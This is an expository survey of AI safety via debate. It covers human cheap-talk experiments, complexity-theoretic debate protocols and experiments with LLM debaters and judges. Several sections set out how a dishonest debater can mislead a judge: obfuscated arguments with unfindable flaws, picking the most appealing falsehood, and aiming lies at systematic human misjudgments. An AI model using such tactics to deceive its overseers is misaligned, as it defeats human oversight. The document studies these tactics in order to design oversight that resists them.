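Experiments on cheap talk with one speaker have repeatedly found that people reveal more information than they would in even the most informative equilibrium. According to Minozzi and Woon, the usual explanation is that people care about more than their own payoffs and may dislike lying. They are not sure how such preferences would affect what speakers say when they compete.

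Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested competing speakers whose payoffs were strictly zero-sum. Participants answered mathematics questions with two possible answers. Two other people, the experts, saw the correct answer, and each then recommended an answer to the participants. One expert gained 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered incorrectly, while the other had the opposite payoffs. The participants knew about these payoffs but not which expert had which.

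With free talk, the participants did better than a control group that answered alone, even though they should have ignored the experts. This was mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth. The participants seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were right.

Some versions of the experiment fined an expert $1, $5 or $15 for each lie. With the usual 11 participants, the difference between complete success and complete failure was $11, so the fines were worth roughly 0.09, 0.45 and 1.36 wins. In the concession example, only the largest fine would matter. But Boudreau and McCubbins found that small fines could work as well as large ones, which suggests that the experts were not just weighing the money.

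The participants could partly check the answers for themselves, so the improvement did not come only from trust in the testimony. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing experts alone did not enable less sophisticated participants to perform as well as sophisticated ones.

Albertazzi and colleagues tested a game like Vaccari's with 192 students. Two senders saw a number, usually close to zero, and a decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. One sender wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other wanted it to be "negative". Larger misstatements cost a sender more. In a second version, only one sender could report.

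| | One sender reports | Both senders report |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Wrong guesses | 27.8% | 26.0% |

Competition did not significantly improve the guesses, and the senders together spent about twice as much on lying. When their reports conflicted, the decision-makers chose each answer about half the time, much like the judge in the concession example. Against such a judge, a sender on the wrong side would profit from misstating the sign for about 94% of the numbers drawn. The rate of wrong guesses suggests that senders did so only about half the time. They may have disliked lying, or they may have been reluctant to pay a guaranteed cost for an uncertain win.

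Competition may also weaken honesty. In *Trust Me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) found that psychological aversion to lying improved welfare in their model and experiment, but that competition between senders led to "inordinate amounts of lying", which receivers failed to recognise. The senders were selling different products, though, not arguing about the same fact.

These results give only weak grounds for expecting AI debaters to be honest. Language models need not behave as people do, even when they exchange messages that carry no penalty. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had small models play a repeated game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. Messages usually made the rate of cooperation steadier from round to round. Lore and Heydari distinguish this pattern from both the babbling that theory predicts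 and the oversharing seen in human subjects, but they did not test whether the messages were true.

Training for wins could also remove an aversion to lying. Suppose one debater always concedes when it has the false answer, its opponent never concedes, and each has the true answer half the time. Under the concession rule, the honest debater wins half of the debates in which it has the true answer and none of the others, so it wins a quarter of all debates and its opponent wins three quarters. Training that rewards only wins would therefore favor the debater that never concedes.

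If debaters choose their own answers and the judge usually sides with the true one, honest debaters win more often, so training would reinforce honesty. But such a judge can already tell true answers from false ones fairly well, so the debate doesn't depend on the debaters' aversion to lying. That aversion is most needed when the judge is easy to mislead, and the developer would then have to reward honesty separately to keep it.

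### The most appealing falsehood

The dishonest debater also has an advantage, because there are usually many false stories and it can pick the one the judge will like best. Suppose the judge sides with the more plausible story, and true and false stories are equally likely to seem plausible. If the honest debater has one true story and its opponent picks the most plausible of n false ones, the honest debater wins with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 10% when n is nine.

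Checks reduce this advantage by ruling out some of the false stories. If each survives the judge's checks with probability q, and the liar knows which ones survive, the honest debater's chance of winning is

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹] / [(n + 1)q].

If one false story in ten survives checking, the honest debater wins 65% of the time against nine false stories but only 10% of the time against 99. So a debater that can invent enough stories can overcome fairly strict checks.

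The honest debater may also have some choice, since several true arguments can support a true answer. It could choose the one the judge will find easiest to follow. But it can use only true arguments, and the most important fact may be dull or hard to explain.

Even an adviser whose interests are close to the listener's may recommend what looks good over what is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and shares the decision-maker's preferences among them, but places no value on choosing none. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when both would be better off with another. Debaters have much less in common with the judge, so they have more reason to do this.

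A flat fine for lying does not affect which falsehood a debater picks once it has decided to lie, because every false story carries the same fine. If the fine grows with the size of the lie, the debater has a reason to stay closer to the truth. It may then choose a story with only one false detail, which could be harder for its opponent to find.

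## When finding the flaw is costly

A false story with only one wrong detail still fails if the opponent can find that detail. Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Much of the theoretical work since 2018 has been an attempt to find debate rules that would make the claim true.

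In most of this work, Alice is the debater who defends an answer and Bob is the one who attacks it.

### From a large claim to a small one

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169. The rules require her to say how many there are in each half of the range, and she claims 95 up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. Her two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one must be wrong. Bob says the second is wrong, because there are only 73 primes in the upper half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number. Alice might have to claim that 951 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 × 317.

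The judge only has to add a few figures and test one number. Each round halves the range, so a range up to 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 330 rounds. Irving and colleagues, who give the general form of this example, use the same method for a long simulation. Alice says how the simulation ends and what it looks like halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

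They also prove a general result. Let q be the question, let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the debaters' statements, and let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out at the end. Alice wins with best play if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true.

Alice can win the debate if she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge's check comes out in her favor. A judge working alone can settle questions that are quick to answer. With one debater, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, and each further round of replies may add harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow as some power of the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play at Go with a limit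 on the number of moves.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Bob can easily count the primes between 501 and 1,000, but nobody could count those in the upper half of a range up to 10¹⁰⁰. If Alice gave a false total for that range, Bob might not know which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

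OpenAI tried debates of this kind with people in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that dishonest debaters in free-form exchanges often dodged questions and steered the judge away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore made each debater support their position with a few short claims. The opponent could object to any claim, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection.

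Dishonest debaters then began to reinterpret their earlier statements to suit whichever claim was under discussion. In response, the team allowed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a given statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the PSPACE result to a larger class of problems called NEXP. But the rules still treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

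### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know it is there.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows it has smaller factors without revealing what they are, and finding them is far harder. Suppose Alice says it has no smaller factors. She picks a number X and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Whichever half he picks, Alice splits it again.

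Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that his argument, a proof that the quick test works, is much easier to check than Alice's. If his proof had a mistake, somebody should have found it, but nobody would expect to find the mistake in hers.

They also give a general method that needs no number theory. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a guesthouse made a profit last year. She picks a related statement that neither debater can settle and argues as follows.

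1. Most of the guests came in winter.
2. If most of the guests came in winter, the guesthouse made a profit.

Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of Alice's lines is false. It is the second if most guests came in winter and the first if they didn't. Bob knows there was no profit, so he knows one line is false, but he can only guess which. Alice can defend whichever line he challenges with two more lines of the same kind. After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 lines, one of which is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, and Bob will find it about 0.1% of the time.

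Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg melts. They found no general way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step. One honest argument had around 30 claims when it was less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are true.

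One debater tells the judge that a complicated argument is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other says that there is probably one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is sound, and almost certainly right if it is obfuscated. The two debates therefore look almost the same, and the judge learns very little from the opponent's objection. A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent cannot show a flaw will accept obfuscated ones, while one who takes the opponent's word that there is a flaw will reject sound ones.

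An honest debater could try to convince the judge that a flaw would have been easy to find, but this can be hard to show even when it is true. After solving many similar problems, a physicist might recognise a sensible way to break one down, but a lay judge can't check this intuition. The judge also can't require that the argument match the debater's real reasoning. An honest expert who used a shortcut may have to replace it with a long argument that the judge can follow, and may be unable to find a mistake in that argument.

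Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify in full. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, a much smaller class whose problems have written solutions that a computer can check quickly, perhaps using coin tosses.

### Writing the whole argument out

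A developer can accept this limit and make Alice write out her entire argument before Bob replies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, show what such a debate can achieve. Their example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and a human expert would take far too long to check every passage.

1. Alice writes out every step of an argument that a person could check if they had enough time.
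2. Bob goes through the steps and names one that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step.

The honest debater does not need much more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend these results to human judgments that vary at random, so the same question sometimes gets different answers.

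Alice can no longer obfuscate by splitting a claim repeatedly. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to check the possible factors one at a time. Since the smaller of two factors could have over 300 digits, she could never finish. If she uses the winter guests instead, she has to write out all 1,024 lines, and Bob can check each one rather than guess, provided a person could judge them.

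This method needs debaters who can predict how a person would judge each step, because a person looks at only a few of them. It also needs a fully written argument that people could check. An expert who recognises the right answer from experience may not have such an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a programmer who would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before a reviewer could object to any of it.

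A long argument can also make a flaw hard to find. If a claim rests on 99 pieces of evidence, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Bob would have to go through them all to choose the one that a person would judge.

The same is true of the 2026 result that a judge has to read very few bits, about 43 for a computation of a trillion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge's checking procedure differs for questions of different lengths. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save very little. But these figures cover only what the judge reads. In the trillion-step debate, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob may have to check all of them. The paper leaves open how much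 a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or if some steps required human value judgments.

### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short because Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and Alice has to say which ones are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, so she gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

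For example, suppose the judge will accept a conclusion if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. With a single round of splitting, the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers "yes". Bob gives a probability, p, that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out as "yes" with probability p, and Alice receives 1/16 if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and lists a claim about each paper.
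3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false claims is. A random draw picks one combination, and v is 1 if it contains a majority for the conclusion and 0 otherwise. Alice receives (v − p)/4 if she said "too low", the negative of this if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
4. Alice picks one paper and says whether Bob's probability for it, p′, is too low or too high.
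5. A person judges the paper. Let h be 1 if the judgment is that it supports the conclusion and 0 if not. Alice receives h − p′ if she said "too low" and p′ − h if she said "too high".

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum. In each round of a longer debate, Alice splits the claim she has picked, Bob gives new probabilities, and the possible reward quadruples.

Suppose first that Alice is right about all 66 papers, but Bob says that the answer is certainly no, so p is 0. She gets nothing in the first step. If Bob then admits that the papers support the conclusion, v is 1 and Alice gets 1/4 for having said that p was too low. If he sticks to "no", at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false in every combination he considers possible, so he underrates the claims by an average of at least 17/66, or about 0.26. Alice picks one that he underrates by at least this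 much, the person finds that the paper supports the conclusion, and Alice gets at least 0.26. Bob can spread his mistake over both stages, but she will still get at least 1/4 on average. If Bob agrees with her from the start, she gets 1/16. An honest Alice can therefore expect at least 1/16 whatever Bob does.

Now suppose that only 49 papers support the conclusion and that Alice has hidden 17 false claims among her 66 so well that neither debater can find them. Bob answers no and gives each of the 66 claims a 74% chance of being true, with exactly 17 always false. His probabilities agree with his answer, so Alice gets nothing in the first three steps. Each of the 66 papers has a 74% chance of supporting the conclusion, so whichever one she picks, she can't expect to gain by saying that 74% is too low or too high, even though Bob hasn't found any of the false claims.

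Bob does badly if Alice knows more than he does about where her mistakes are. The main theorem therefore shows that for any strategy Alice might use, there is an estimator whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. Alice's expected reward in the example is then at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/16 + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob uses enough computation.

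The paper describes the extra computation as modest compared with Alice's, but this depends on how many subclaims she makes at each step. For q subclaims, Bob's strategy may need a number of operations that grows with 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The paper treats q as a small constant, but building this estimator for a debate about 99 papers would be impractical. The proof also shows only that the estimator exists. It constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which a developer would not have, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

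The rewards in the example use the number 4 because the majority claim is stable with ρ = 4. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of a change in each subclaim's answer is at most ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.

The theorem has two further limits. It holds on average over the questions used in training, so Alice might still do better by lying about a particular question. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. If Alice commits first, and almost all questions have stable arguments with subclaims she can answer, she answers almost all of the questions correctly.

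### Looking for the flaw at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) sets out rules for the same class of problems without these two limits. Three things happen at each level of the debate.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in her answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses.
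3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The debate moves on to that subclaim.

At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

In the example of the 99 papers, suppose Alice vouches for two thirds of them and her conclusion is false. She has then misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of the papers, so a random paper from those she vouched for is misreported with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she vouches for only 50, Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding one she misreported. The table shows how his chances depend on her claim.

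| Papers Alice vouches for, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if her conclusion is | Chance that Bob picks a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be the same as the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers would, if they were all reversed, reverse the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has misreported must form such a block. Bob chooses a probability pᵢ for each subclaim so that he has as good a chance as possible of hitting any block she might have used. That chance is

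1/ρ = max over p of [ min over sensitive blocks B of Σᵢ∈ᴮ pᵢ ].

This is the value of a small zero-sum game in which Alice chooses where to put her mistakes and Bob chooses where to look. He can find the best probabilities for looking in each place from the structure of her argument alone, without knowing whether any subclaim is true.

The measure, ρ, depends on what Alice claims. If she says that a 100-line proof is correct, an error in any line would make her wrong. Bob can do no better than pick a line at random, so ρ is 100. If she says that line 37 is false and all the others are true, her conclusion that the proof is wrong depends on line 37 alone. Bob will pick that line, so ρ is 1.

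If the debate has d levels and each level has sensitivity at most ρ, a false answer loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. The next table uses ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims at each level.

| Levels | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3,067 | 9.5 billion |

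About 3,000 debates is a lot, but far less work than checking billions of claims.

Honesty is a dominant strategy under these rules, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer each subclaim always wins. Bob's best method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, and its guarantee applies to each question separately. This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. But in a single debate with five levels, a false answer could win with a probability of up to 1,023/1,024, so honesty may improve Alice's chance of winning by only about 0.1 percentage points. To give her a strong reason to be honest, a developer has to repeat the debate many times or keep it shallow.

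No other rules can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose that Alice's whole argument is visible, that each claim at the bottom level is a separate question for human judgment, and that each level has a sensitivity of at least ρ. An honest Bob and the judge work together and can look up the human judgment on m of those claims. If they are to be right with probability at least 1 − ε whether or not Alice's conclusion is true, then

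m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For five levels with ρ = 4 and 95% accuracy, Bob and the judge need at least 922 such judgments. Bob can predict most of them, so this is a limit on the total work, not on the human judge's time. The proof shows that however they choose which claims to examine, there is some set of claims that they will rarely examine and that would reverse the conclusion if changed. Unless they examine one of these claims, they cannot tell a true conclusion from a false one.

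The lower bound treats human judgment as a black box: the only way to find out how a person would judge a claim is to ask them or predict their answer. Faster methods of checking exist for ordinary computer programs because the checker can use the program's code, but nobody has the code for human judgment. According to the paper, some weaker assumption about how people judge might still allow better rules. Bob might also be able to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

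If an argument is stable enough, the judge may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. It shows that a judge can verify a single system's work on these by checking a random sample of the answers, as long as the system also proves that it carried out the rest of the computation correctly. If changing 1% of the answers could never alter the result, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 answers, however many there are in total. In the most efficient version, the proof is secure only against a liar with limited computing power. The method also requires the entire computation to be specified in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. But for problems that both methods can handle, random checks on a stable argument can replace much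 of the checking that the original proposal assigned to a rival debater.

### Claims that are true but fragile

Stability is a reasonable requirement for a conclusion based on many uncertain pieces of evidence. If a mistake in any one of 99 studies would reverse the verdict of a drug review, readers should be suspicious of the review. But a mathematical proof depends on every line, and a claim that a contract has no loopholes or that a program is secure can also depend on every line.

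Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. If Alice's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, Bob can deny it while giving each subclaim a 99% chance. When Alice picks one and a person confirms it, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01. The paper regards this as erring on the side of safety, because the rules provide no way to distinguish sound fragile arguments from unsound ones.

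Alice needs only one stable argument and is free to look for it. For example, she could say that three independent proofs reach the same result and that two would be enough. That step is stable, with ρ = 1.5. But once Bob picks one of the proofs, she has to defend every line of it, so the argument is fragile again at the next level.

Under the October 2026 rules, fragility can also give a debater reason to exaggerate. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, so the true answer is yes, and that the rules allow a sensitivity ρ of up to 4. If Alice reports the 50 papers accurately, ρ is 50 and she loses immediately. If she instead vouches for 66 papers, misreporting 16 of them, Bob picks a misreported paper 24% of the time, so she wins 76% of single debates. If she gives the false answer and says that 66 papers fail to support the conclusion, when only 49 do, she misreports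 17 papers and wins 74% of the time.

An accurate report therefore always loses, and exaggerating in favor of the true answer does hardly any better than lying for the false one. With 11 debates instead of one, the exaggeration and the lie would each survive less than 5% of the time, but the accurate report would still lose. A developer could use the rules to reject all three arguments, but not to learn which answer is right.

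Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can make many tasks more robust. Majority voting corrects occasional human slips, but it doesn't protect a conclusion that depends on every step. If one person judges each line of a 100-line proof, changing one answer, or 1% of the total, reverses the verdict. If five people judge each line, changing three of the 500 answers, or 0.6%, is enough.

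Another possibility, suggested in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is to require formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest. The proofs would be written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer could check every line. This would help wherever the fragile part of an argument can be stated formally. The claim that a contract has no loopholes usually can't be stated this way, because it depends on how a court would read the wording.

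### A judge who is wrong at the last step

All of these guarantees define the correct answer in terms of human judgments about the small claims at the bottom level of the debate. If people are wrong about those claims, the rules will lead the debaters to the answer that follows from the mistakes.

Stable arguments can tolerate some errors, but a lying Alice will look for the ones that help her. Suppose that only 49 of the 99 papers support the conclusion and that she vouches for 66. If people judge every paper correctly, Bob's random choice exposes her 17 times out of 66. Now suppose that there are e papers that people wrongly take to support the conclusion, perhaps because the abstracts claim more than the data show. Alice makes sure that these are among her 17 false claims. The chance of exposing her falls to

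(17 − e)/66.

With eight such papers, it is 14% instead of 26%. With 17, she wins every debate, and repeating the debate doesn't help.

Mistakes in the other direction hurt an honest Alice. If people wrongly reject 5 of the 66 papers that support her conclusion, she loses about 8% of the time when the paper is chosen at random. But if Bob knows which 5 they reject and can choose freely, he will pick one of them every time. The developer should therefore pick the paper at random instead of letting Bob choose. The developer also shouldn't reject an answer after a single loss in a series of debates, because an honest Alice would lose at least one debate in 11 more than half the time.

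In prover-estimator debate, a systematic error also affects Bob's probabilities. His reward depends on what the judge will say, so if he knows that people misread a certain kind of paper, he does best to predict the misreading. Alice gains nothing by correcting him, because the judge would side with him at the last step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic human error among the problems it leaves open. Asking more people reduces errors they make independently, but it does not help when an abstract misleads nearly everyone who reads it.

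## How trained debaters and real judges behave

A theorist can assume how well the debaters play and how often the judge errs, but an experimenter has to measure both. In many experiments on AI debate, two debaters defend assigned answers, exactly one of which is correct. The judge's accuracy then equals the honest debater's win rate, and 50% means honesty gave no advantage. A higher rate doesn't prove that debate helped, because the judge might have done as well alone. Most experimenters therefore also measure what the judge believed before the debate, or how well the judge does in consultancy, where a single debater argues without an opponent.

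### Early experiments with hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits in 2018. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters were search programs that took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and they could not fake a pixel. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

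Later experiments used language, and most asked questions about short stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people both argued and judged. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models argued. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without debaters.

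Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' more persuasive arguments, so the extra persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on debates against itself, and judges were also more accurate with the trained debaters (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

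But a debater can quote a sentence only if the story contains it, so these experiments gave the honest side evidence that depends on the state. The judges also had a lot to gain from quotations because they could not read the story themselves. Khan and colleagues found a smaller advantage when the judge could read it too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges in these tasks did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question on their own.

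### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker judge. In their version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. The proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argues alone for an answer it chose. In some earlier experiments, the consultant had to defend answers it would not have given, which made consultancy look worse.

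The study used 976 programming contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which solutions were right.

The judges were scored by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. The F1 score for incorrect solutions combines the share of the judge's rejections that are right with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejects, and the score for correct solutions does the same for approvals. A judge that approves everything when 60% of solutions are correct has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because it never catches an incorrect solution.

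| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
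| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, and the differences for the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. Where debate helped, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. Part of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

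Elasky and colleagues found that two things separated the successful pairings from the others. One was that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, since this was true of all the debater models, including those in the pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, a judge who had read only the solution could classify it about as well as the critic could, so the critic had little to add.

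The other condition was that the judge had to check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. The researchers reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The table shows how often it had done so when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate | Judge checks after the critic's opening only |
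|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The judges in the last two rows checked less when they had a critic to listen to. We would expect this failure from the theory of checkable claims, in which a critic is useful because it tells the judge where to look. If the judge just summarises both speeches and picks the more convincing one, it makes no difference that the critic's claims can be checked.

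Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as a judge who read the whole debate. This is not necessarily evidence against debates with many rounds, because these rebuttals were ordinary speeches, while the protocols that theorists study use each round to narrow the dispute to a smaller claim. The experiment also did not establish whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

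Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, and call their two conditions a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so it is unclear what would happen if only one held. The checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they are a poor guide to what judges do when the critic misleads them.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an expanded account of the work, gives some reason to worry about this. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from problem difficulty, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly rubber-stamping the critic, even though the prompt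 tells them to solve the problem themselves.

The same account also covers three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, the comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no speeches. The proposer's advocacy had lowered the judge's score, and the critic only brought it back to about the same level. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, however, debate raised the judge's score from 0.661 on the solution alone to 0.833.

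One commenter objected that the design was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic can endorse the proposer's solution, and both can win or both can lose, so the game isn't zero-sum. A critic that is free to agree has no obvious reason to object to a sound solution, so its disagreement alone is some evidence of a flaw. If the critic were rewarded only for defeating the proposer, it would do best to disagree every time, and its disagreement alone would give the judge no information about the solution.

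### People who start out wrong

Human judges have prior beliefs, which debate might correct or strengthen. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

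Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true claim and one false claim in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Each person chose a claim, read a debate and chose again.

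| Human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentages in the first row correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing at random would also have raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to about 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The evidence is stronger when it includes people from another part of the experiment, who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Across both sets, 61.3% were right after reading the debate, so the honest debater had a modest advantage with these judges.

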